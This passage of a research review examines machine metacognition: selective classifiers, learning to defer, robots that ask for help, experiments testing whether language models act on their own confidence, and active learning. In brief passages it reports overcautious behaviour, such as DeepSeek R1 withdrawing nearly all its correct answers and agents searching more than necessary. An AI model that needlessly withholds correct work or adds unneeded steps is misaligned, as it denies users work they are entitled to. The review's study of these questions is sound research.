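The only information this decision uses about an image is the strength of the network's output. A different score can give very different results for the same network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was more than 20% with this score and 10% with the simpler one. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference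 came entirely from the monitoring.

A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every error. A network that is right 93.5% of the time could then answer about 94% of images with a 1% error rate, well above the 78.6% that Geifman and El-Yaniv achieved. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain that such shortfalls can come from inherently ambiguous images, a weak model, a score that ranks answers badly, too little test data, or conditions that change after training.

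Rabanser and Papernot also show that common recalibration methods do little to close the gap, because they rescale the scores but rarely change their order. Recalibration still matters under Chow's rule, where the threshold is a fixed probability. But if the user specifies the coverage, only the order of the scores matters, so discrimination is more important than calibration.

A language model that is poor at telling its correct answers from its errors may have to discard many correct answers to avoid mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. In a random pair of one correct answer and one error, the correct answer had the higher confidence 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. It would still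 have to discard about 28% if the correct answer had the higher confidence 85% of the time, which is the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work on factual questions.

### A rejection function trained with the predictor

A threshold added after training cannot affect what the network has learned. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, illustrate why this might be wasteful with an exam that has ten questions, each on a different topic, of which students must answer any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob's mother makes him study all ten. Alice will probably do better, because she has spent all her time on questions she will answer.

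SelectiveNet has one output that predicts the category and another that determines whether the network answers. Training adjusts both to reduce the error rate on the images the network answers, with a penalty if the share it answers falls below the user's target. A third output, used only during training, classifies every training image. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of images before learning useful features.

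On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than an ordinary network that abstained when its largest output fell below a threshold. The error rate fell from 1.05% to 0.86% at 80% coverage and from 0.42% to 0.32% at 70%. These are large relative improvements but amount to only one or two fewer errors per thousand answers.

Training gives the selection output new information about which images the predictor tends to get wrong. The selection output also draws on the network's internal representation of the image, not just on the strength of its best answer. Selection also affects the predictor, since an image the network is unlikely to select contributes little to the training loss. If giving up on the last two of the four questions raised the model's chances on the first two to 0.97 and 0.85, its expected penalty would fall from 0.85 to 0.78.

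### Deferring to an expert

When a model abstains, someone else often has to decide. Chow's rule, with a fixed c, gives every abstention the same penalty, but a human expert may be much better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at detecting the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to account for the expert's errors.

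If the only aim is to minimise errors, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is the same on every example. If an expert has a 70% chance of answering each of the four questions correctly, the expected loss is 0.3 on each, and the rule becomes Chow's rule with c = 0.3.

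Now suppose the expert's chances are 0.98, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The system should defer the first and fourth questions and answer the second and third itself, averaging 0.82 errors. If it deferred the two questions it was least confident about, it would average 0.95. So it should defer the question it is most confident about and keep one that it has only a 60% chance of getting right. Deferral is therefore a poor sign of self-doubt, and a researcher who treated it like a monkey's decision to decline a test would misread it.

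*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains such a system by treating deferral as an extra category alongside the possible answers. Each training example raises the score of the correct answer, and also that of deferral if the expert got the example right. As with SelectiveNet, training the predictor and the deferral rule together can help. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analyses how much worse training them in stages can be, and finds a similar disadvantage in an experiment on CIFAR-10.

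Experts also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the proportion of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The system in the paper uses the expert's recent performance as well as the current case.

Mou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time like that of three real annotators. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

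Most of the improvement came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether she has.

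Learning to defer therefore adds information about the expert, not about the system itself. A system that tracks a radiologist's fatigue, for example, is monitoring her cognition rather than its own. Only its estimate of how likely it is to be right could count as self-evaluation.

### Asking for help

A system that defers stops working on that case, whereas one that asks for help gets a reply that can change what it does next.

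*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an early system of this kind. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and KnowNo adds an option for anything not on the list. The language model then assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those above a cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

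To set the cutoff, Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations with known correct actions. If the user wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the cutoff has to be low enough for the correct option to pass in slightly more than 85% of the examples. Suppose this gives a cutoff of 0.25. If the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot asks. If they get 0.8 and 0.1, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

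In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to the language model. The target success rate was 75%. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. Without help, it completed 38%. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a set level, had about the same success rate but asked for help at 72% of the steps.

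KnowNo guarantees its success rate only if people answer correctly, the robot can carry out its chosen action, the language model's prompt describes the scene accurately and new situations resemble the calibration examples. The guarantee does not require the language model's confidence to be accurate. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters regardless of what they stood for. The planner still chose correctly 87% of the time, the same as with their usual model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The amount of help a system needs is therefore better evidence of how well it monitors itself than its success rate is.

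One could object that the robot's question is about bowls, not about its own thinking. Carruthers and Williams made the same point about monkeys that look for food before choosing a tube. But KnowNo's question depends on how the language model distributes probability over possible actions, which is a fact about the model's own processing. Whether that dependence makes the question a judgment about the processing is as debatable for the robot as for the monkey.

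Language-model agents, which use a language model to choose their actions, face similar decisions, such as whether to ask the user what a request means or search for a fact. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Metacognition in LLMs* that better self-monitoring could help models recognise when they need clarification. But a single confidence score is not enough to determine what kind of help a model needs. Yona and colleagues point out that a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer it.

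In the third of the four questions, the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, so answering has an expected loss of 0.4, while abstaining has a loss of 0.3. Suppose that asking the user to clarify adds a loss of 0.05. If the question is ambiguous and the reply raises the model's chance to 0.95, the total expected loss is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If the model lacks the fact, the reply leaves its chance at 0.6, so it should abstain, for a total loss of 0.35. Searching would have been better in that case. The best choice therefore depends on why the model is uncertain, as well as on its chance of being right.

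Yona and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be the "control layer" of an agent, determining when it searches and how much it trusts what it finds. Without it, the software around the model has to rely on cruder rules, such as searching for every question of a certain type. They cite several studies in which agents searched more than necessary. Tests that score only the final answer can miss this problem, because an agent may do well by looking everything up.

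A model may contain useful information about uncertainty that doesn't guide its choices. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and used it to improve decisions about when to use tools. The improvement depended on this outside intervention, not on the model's own judgment. Testing whether language models act on their own confidence requires separate experiments.

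### Whether filtering is control

The first three of the four questions for judging a possible case of metacognition have different answers for these designs.

| Design | What does it monitor? | What does the result change? | Does altering the signal alter the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold after training | Strength of its best answer | Whether it releases the answer | Yes, if the score crosses the threshold |
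| Learned rejection | Signs that it will make an error | Whether it releases the answer; in training, also what the predictor learns | Yes, if the score crosses the threshold |
| Learning to defer | Its own chance of being right and the expert's | Who decides | Yes, if it changes which chance is higher |
| KnowNo | How many actions have a high enough probability | Whether it asks, and what it does next | Yes, if an option crosses the cutoff and changes whether exactly one remains |
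| Agent that decides when to search | Perhaps its uncertainty, perhaps only the type of question | What information it has for its next step | Needs testing for each model |

In the first four designs, the link from signal to behaviour is written into the program. Metcalfe and Finn needed careful experiments to find evidence of such a link in people. But a score can control behaviour without being a self-evaluation. SelectiveNet's selection output might respond only to blur in the photographs, much as a monkey might judge that a trial is difficult without judging itself. One could test whether the score predicts SelectiveNet's own errors better than it predicts the errors of another network trained on the same images. This test would be similar to the experiment in which the Target predicted their own recognition better than a Judge could.

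A threshold blocks an answer only after the network has finished classifying the image. The network would have done the same computation without the threshold, and it never receives the result of the comparison. Koriat and Helstrup describe control as operations that "initiate, modify, and regulate the course of basic processes", and the threshold does none of these things to the classification.

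The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science further supports this objection by interpreting Nelson and Narens's account in terms of feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a system tests whether its state matches a goal, acts to reduce any difference and then tests again. A filter tests only once, so it doesn't check whether anything has improved.

Nelson and Narens explicitly count terminating an action as control. Their model of memory even includes a filter, in which a person compares a retrieved answer with a confidence threshold before giving it. If Koriat and Goldsmith's students exercised control when they left a question blank, a classifier that withholds an answer seems to exercise control too.

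Whether a filter exercises control depends on where the object-level process ends. If the process is classifying an image, the filter acts too late to terminate it, but if the process is answering a question, the filter stops it before the final step. The second interpretation fits Nelson and Narens better because they treat giving the answer as part of retrieval. By their definition, a filter exercises control, but only over the last step.

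People can do more with their doubts than abstain. Nelson and Narens describe how someone who doubts her first answer may keep searching her memory. If she finds nothing better, she may lower her threshold for answering and give the first answer after all. A classifier that abstains does not look at the image again. KnowNo is closer to the person in this respect, because the reply to its question determines the robot's next action.

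If filters count as control, the coupling requirement has an awkward consequence. Suppose an engineer runs two identical networks, records the confidence scores of the first without using them, and adds a threshold to the second. The first is like Nelson and Narens's spy, since its monitoring changes nothing. The second meets the requirement if its score is a genuine self-evaluation. Only the second could therefore count as part of a metacognitive system, even though both networks process every image identically. A defender of the requirement can accept this by saying that metacognition belongs to the whole system, not the network alone. Or she can require monitoring to feed back into the process it evaluates. That would exclude simple filters, including a student's decision to leave a doubtful answer blank and move on.

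## Whether language models act on their own confidence

In a selective classifier, an engineer writes the rule that uses a score to decide when to abstain. A language model needs no such rule, because declining is one of the answers it can produce. It may decline because its confidence is low, which would be coupling, or because the question resembles those that models usually decline, which would not.

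### Free abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in four phases. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and focused on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first phase, the model had to choose an option, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another run, they showed the model its own answer and asked for a verbal rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". As in Koriat and Goldsmith's compulsory test, the model could not abstain when either measure was taken.

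In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and advice to be cautious. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. For every hundred questions, it gave about 34 fewer correct answers than before but only 23 fewer wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

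GPT-4o's earlier confidence was the best predictor of when it would abstain. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's general difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. According to the curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted for confidence alone, GPT-4o would abstain on 69% of questions when it was 40% confident and on 16% when it was 90% confident. But confidence left much of the behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is perfect prediction. The model's implicit confidence threshold for abstaining is also uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77%, but their coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%.

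### Steering the signal

The third phase tested causation. Kumaran and colleagues needed access to a model's internal activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They selected questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and calculated the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They then averaged the activations separately for 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space, and added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations on 500 new questions.

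Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering clearly affected how often Gemma abstained, but it is less clear which signal it changed. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every answer. The gap used to build the steering direction is therefore the quantity that determines whether Gemma abstains. Steering along that direction might directly raise or lower the probability of the abstention option without changing how confident Gemma is in its answers.

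The two sets of questions did differ more in confidence in the answer (64% against 29%) than in confidence in abstaining (12% against 27%), so the direction probably captures some of both. Kumaran and colleagues also estimated that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift of confidence between the answers and abstention, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to abstention. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they wanted to explain, so this analysis does not answer the objection.

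Gemma's accuracy is a further reason for doubt. When steering made it answer only a third of the questions, it got 59.2% of those answers right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions. The additional abstentions were hardly concentrated on questions it would have got wrong. Steering would produce this pattern if it directly made Gemma more likely to choose the abstention option, but also if it acted through a confidence signal that tracked correctness poorly.

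A better test would build the direction from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and then check whether steering with it changed abstention in the second. Kumaran and colleagues used the second phase because they wanted the confidence signal that was active while Gemma decided whether to abstain. Their results suggest that this test is feasible, since activations from the first phase predicted both the rescaled probabilities (R² of 0.58) and the verbal ratings (R² of 0.39). Researchers could also check whether steering changes Gemma's verbal ratings, or whether it makes Gemma choose the fifth option when that option is an ordinary answer.

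### Instructed thresholds and verbal ratings

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The model abstained more often when the threshold was higher, and the instructed threshold and the model's earlier confidence had effects of similar size. Whether the model or the person who set the threshold controls the abstention is a separate question.

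GPT-4o did not follow the thresholds exactly. It was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a threshold of about 1.80C − 97.6, where C is its confidence in percentage points. For a model that followed the instruction, that threshold would equal C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only 46%, and at 55% confidence it would abstain about half the time even with a threshold of 1%.

This may not be a failure of control. The researchers calculated C from the model's output probabilities, and GPT-4o may have been comparing the threshold with a lower estimate of its own. The prompt also described the fifth option as asking an "oracle" for advice, which makes it more attractive than an option to give up.

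The verbal ratings separated correct answers from errors less well than the rescaled probabilities did, but they improved predictions of abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B even when the probabilities were taken into account. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models may have an evaluative signal separate from the strength of the evidence for each answer, though they acknowledge that their results do not establish a separate second-order process. Two imperfect measures of a single signal would also each improve the prediction, just as two inaccurate thermometers together give a better estimate of the temperature than either does alone.

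### Delegating an answer or taking it back

Other experiments give models a choice like those in animal research. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed a Delegate Game in which a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose earlier performance it has seen. A model that uses its own confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

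Ackerman compared whether each model delegated a question with whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Like the comparison between the Target and the Judge, this tests whether a model has information about itself beyond a general sense of which questions are hard. Many models had such information, but the highest partial correlation was only 0.3.

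That measure penalises a model whose confidence is inaccurate, even if the model relies completely on that confidence. Ackerman therefore also correlated delegation with how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a tendency acquired in training may have hidden some of their sensitivity to confidence.

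A second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. As a baseline, other prompts told the models that the answer had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but only the GPT models' success could not be explained by any of the alternatives Ackerman tested. Success in this game was not associated with success in delegation, so a model may be able to use one kind of information about itself and not another.

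*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items across six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of these areas, each model had to keep or withdraw every answer after giving it. The main measure is the percentage of errors a model withdraws minus the percentage of correct answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 50% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers scores 40 points.

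Eight models averaged at least 15 points, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.4) and GPT-5.4 (27.9). Five models kept almost all their answers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored −1.0. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in each of the five areas, even though nearly all its answers were correct in four of them.

Cacioli describes keeping every answer as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because the battery, unlike Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure, does not compare the decision with a separate measure of confidence. The scores of accurate models also depend on very few errors. Sonnet scored 93 points in one area, where it answered 97.7% of the 88 items correctly and so made only two mistakes.

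In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors but does not regulate. But even if a hint guaranteed a correct answer, a model would earn more on average by answering directly whenever its chance of being right without the hint was above 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so its chance may have been above 50% on nearly every question. Showing that it does not act on low confidence would require harder questions.

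### Agents that carry on regardless

The strongest evidence against coupling comes from tasks in which models act as agents. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight domains and classed a domain as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then attempted two-part tasks in which each part required skills from a different domain. They could do a part themselves, use a tool or refer it to someone else.

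The main measure was the proportion of weak-domain parts that a model attempted on its own and got wrong. This was 60.0% when the models had no information about their strengths and weaknesses, and 60.5% when Wang showed them their own scores. Adding an instruction about how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. It fell to 14.3% when an external router made the decision instead and enforced limits based on the scores. Wang concludes that the models know something about their limits but fail to act on it, a gap similar to the one Vaghi and colleagues proposed for people with OCD.

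Some of the router's success follows from the definition of failure, which excludes abstention and delegation. A router that referred every weak-domain part to someone else would have a failure rate of zero, even if nobody completed any of those parts. In one comparison, Wang's router reached that rate by referring 48.4% of all parts. Methods that used confidence in individual questions referred the same number but failed on about 30% to 32% of weak-domain parts. The comparison favours the router because the measure counts only failures on weak-domain parts, which are the parts the router refers.

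A fairer test is the share of parts the whole system gets right. With helpers who were correct about half the time, the router raised this from 37.3% to 47.5%. This 10.2-point gain is much smaller than the 46-point fall in failures. Nearly 39% of the referrals were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed on those parts.

Comparing models that were given their scores with models that were not is more informative, because the model made the decision in both cases. But this tests whether a model uses information in its prompt, which is not the same as monitoring. Being told that it is weak at arithmetic in general also need not lower a model's confidence in a particular sum.

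Wang's own results raise the possibility that monitoring was the problem. On separate tasks that combined two domains, the models' average confidence was above 73% but their accuracy was below 54%. An agent that acted on such confidence would often attempt tasks and fail. The benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge does not settle this, because it is the size of the difference in accuracy between two question formats and uses no confidence ratings.

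Wang also reports that 20 people doing the tasks had no such failures. But they scored close to the maximum on the basic questions, so they had few real weaknesses to act on.

### Doubt inserted from outside

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, reaches nearly the opposite diagnosis. Four small open-weight models worked through mathematics problems step by step, stating after each step their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron selected problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in each faulty solution.

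The models' stated confidence barely reflected their mistakes. At the step containing the first error, their average confidence in the solution was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors in Llama and at no more than 1.6% of errors in each of the other models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones little better than chance.

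Theron then stopped each solution just after a mistake, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The two versions differed only in the numbers. To measure the harm from false alarms, Theron did the same after correct steps.

| Model | Correct in the end, after an error: 95% tag | After an error: 10% tag | After a sound step: 95% tag | After a sound step: 10% tag |
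|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

This is good evidence that stated confidence can affect later reasoning, since the mistake was the same in both versions. The figures in the table come from prompts with no instruction to react to low confidence. With an instruction to re-examine the work if confidence in the solution fell below 50%, the advantage of the low tag grew in every model except Mistral, and Phi-4 recovered from 38.5% of its errors.

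Inserting doubt helps overall only if the proportion of insertions that follow real errors exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain from inserting doubt after an error and L is the loss from inserting it after a sound step. For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56% of insertions must follow errors. For Mistral the figure is 67%. A model that responded to doubt but raised it at random could easily become worse at mathematics.

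In Theron's models, then, stated confidence can affect behaviour, but the confidence the models state themselves contains almost no useful information. The experimenter supplied the 10%, and a model might respond to it as it would to a reader's comment that something looked wrong. Theron also did not test whether the probabilities of the words the models wrote revealed errors better than their stated confidence did. If they did, the problem would be that the models have a useful signal but fail to report it.

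### Control of internal activations

Abstaining changes what a model outputs, but Nelson and Narens's idea of control also includes changing the process that produces the output. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this second kind of control by adapting neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and try to change it.

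Researchers chose a direction in a model's activation space, such as one separating descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They then gave the model example sentences, each labelled by which side of that direction its activations had fallen on. The model had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would produce a given label, or shift its activations while processing a sentence they supplied. Models from the Llama and Qwen families predicted labels above chance, and Llama models could often write sentences with the requested effect. Llama models did best when the direction had a clear meaning.

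That last result suggests a simpler explanation, because a model can produce "immoral" activations by writing about something immoral. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier could predict the labels from the input words alone about as well as Llama did. When they used a direction with no clear meaning, trained on shuffled labels, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. They argue that the control results may likewise show only that models can control what they write.

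This explanation fits the writing task better than the task with supplied sentences, where the model does not choose the words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes that the earlier positive results do not rule out superficial mechanisms. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates the possibilities by varying who writes the sentences. If another model writes them, the model under test cannot succeed by using access to its own activations to choose the words. It might still succeed by processing the same words differently, which would be a stronger form of control. The paper reports limited control.

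Even clear success in neurofeedback would not show whether a model's control depends on its monitoring. The experimenter measures the activations and tells the model the result, so the model could control a process without monitoring it.

### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues find that researchers on language models disagree about what metacognition is and whether models have it. Much of the disagreement about whether models act on their confidence comes from what each experiment treats as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues and Ackerman mostly used output probabilities, Theron used percentages that the models wrote, and Wang supplied scores from earlier tests. A model's behaviour could depend on one of these but not another.

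The measures of success differ too. Suppose an agent is 80% confident about each of ten tasks in a weak domain, acts whenever its confidence is above 50%, and gets six wrong. It has followed its confidence exactly, but its failure rate in MIRROR would be 60%. A failure rate alone cannot distinguish inaccurate confidence from poor control sensitivity.

The type of task may also matter. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested answered with a single number immediately after reading the options. In Gemma, the confidence signal was almost absent before the options appeared and easy to detect afterwards. In a long solution or an agent's task, there is no single point at which the model decides, and it has to detect a problem while working on something else.

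Prompts and the choice of models also affect the results. The prompt that made GPT-4o abstain on more than half the questions made Llama 3.1 70B abstain on only 4%, so Kumaran and colleagues left that model out of their analysis. MIRROR includes it and four other Llama models. Gemma largely ignored the wording of the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o, and Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that made it abstain reliably. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention therefore applies to models that can be induced to abstain, and other models may still answer regardless of their confidence.

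Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The battery includes the most recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it does not compare their decisions to keep or withdraw answers with separate ratings of their confidence. Among its models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, while a reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept nearly all of them. Ackerman found weaker links between confidence and behaviour in models' reasoning modes, but by the time these models answered, their probabilities were so concentrated on one option that there was little variation left to correlate with behaviour. A better test for such models would measure confidence during the reasoning and see whether changing it makes the model check a step, start again or stop.

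## Active learning compared with human study choice

A language model's confidence can determine what it learns, as well as whether it declines a question. In active learning, a program selects the unlabelled examples that seem most useful to a model, often those the model is most uncertain about, and a person labels only those. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) uses ideas from this research to explain how people direct their own learning.

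### The cycle

Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015), in *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, give the example of a credit card company that wants to detect fraud. The company has plenty of transactions, but a reviewer has to check each one before a model can learn from it. The company first trains a model on a few transactions that the reviewer has already labelled. The model then estimates the probability that each unlabelled transaction is fraudulent, and a scoring rule uses these probabilities to rank the transactions. The reviewer labels those at the top, and the company retrains the model with the new labels. This cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

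The University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides, lists three common scoring rules. Suppose a model sorts animal photos into cats, lynxes and dogs. It gives photo A probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and photo B probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. In the table, p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ is the second highest.

| Rule | Score | Photo A | Photo B | Photo chosen |
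|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ (highest wins) | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ (lowest wins) | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ (highest wins) | 1.07 bits | 1.57 bits | B |

The model gives dog a very low probability in photo A, so a label would decide between cat and lynx, which have similar probabilities. In photo B, all three animals are still plausible. With only two categories, the rules always agree, because each selects the photo whose probabilities are closest to 50/50.

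Markant and colleagues tested which rule best describes how people choose what to study. Students designed television "antennas" by adjusting the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. They rated how likely each design was to receive each of three channels, then learned which one it received. The margin rule best fitted 56% of the students and the entropy rule 30%, while the other 14% tended to choose designs they could already classify with confidence.

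Of the 32 students who followed margin, 23 learned how to classify the antennas, compared with 13 of the other 25. The researchers had expected students who followed entropy to learn best, because an ideal learner would get more information that way. People may find it easier to learn from an answer that decides between two possibilities. The ratings are an imperfect guide to what the students believed, because their accuracy had no consequences. On about a third of trials, the students barely moved the cursor from its random starting position, so the researchers had to discard those ratings.

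### Uncertainty that is not worth reducing

A learner can be very uncertain about an answer that would teach it almost nothing. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, give the example of tossing a coin that one believes to be fair. The result is completely unpredictable, but neither heads nor tails would change that belief much. A model that selects examples by entropy will keep choosing ones whose labels are unpredictable but uninformative.

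Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, instead choose the example whose label should reveal most about the model's parameters, θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Their score, known as BALD, is

BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ(H[y | x, θ]),

where H is entropy and D is the labelled data so far. H[y | x, D] is the model's total uncertainty about the label y of example x. The expectation E_θ is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the model knew the right parameters. The difference is what the label can be expected to teach it.

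Suppose the model gives each of two photos a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy alone ranks the photos as equally useful. One photo is so blurred that every plausible setting of the parameters gives 50/50, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The other is a sharp picture of an unfamiliar breed. Half the plausible settings give a 100% chance of a cat and half give a 100% chance of a dog, so its score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

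Information about a model's parameters can be useless for the predictions it has to make. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, describe a model that must predict outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 but receives labels for inputs at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the parameters goes to infinity, while the information gained about any of those predictions goes to zero. In one of their experiments, enlarging the pool made BALD less accurate because a larger pool contains more unusual examples for it to select. They propose scoring an example by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about the prediction for a randomly chosen input of the kind the model will face.

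An example's usefulness depends on more than uncertainty, as the title of *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) suggests. Noisy examples are not learnable, and very unusual ones may not be worth learning.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures, and no method reliably beat random selection. The models failed to learn roughly 25% to 30% of the examples, such as "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?", which requires outside knowledge. The methods chose many of these examples early because the models remained uncertain about them. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly such examples, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. This explains the failure but is not a practical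 remedy, because the researchers identified the unlearnable examples by training on the whole labelled pool.

### When random selection wins

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods with random selection on text, images and tables of data, running each experiment 50 times. It ranked the methods by their average accuracy over the whole labelling process. The ranking also included an "oracle" that was allowed to check which new label would improve test accuracy most.

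| Method | CIFAR-10 photos | USPS digits | News text | Average over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Least confidence | 2.6 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| BALD | 13.0 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Entropy | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| Random selection | 9.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

*Average rank out of 13, where 1 is best.*

Margin ranked above random selection on all seven datasets. But random selection beat entropy on the news text, BALD on the photos, and both entropy and least confidence on the digits. The benchmark may also overstate the advantage of active learning, because the researchers chose its tabular datasets partly for showing a clear gap between most methods and random selection.

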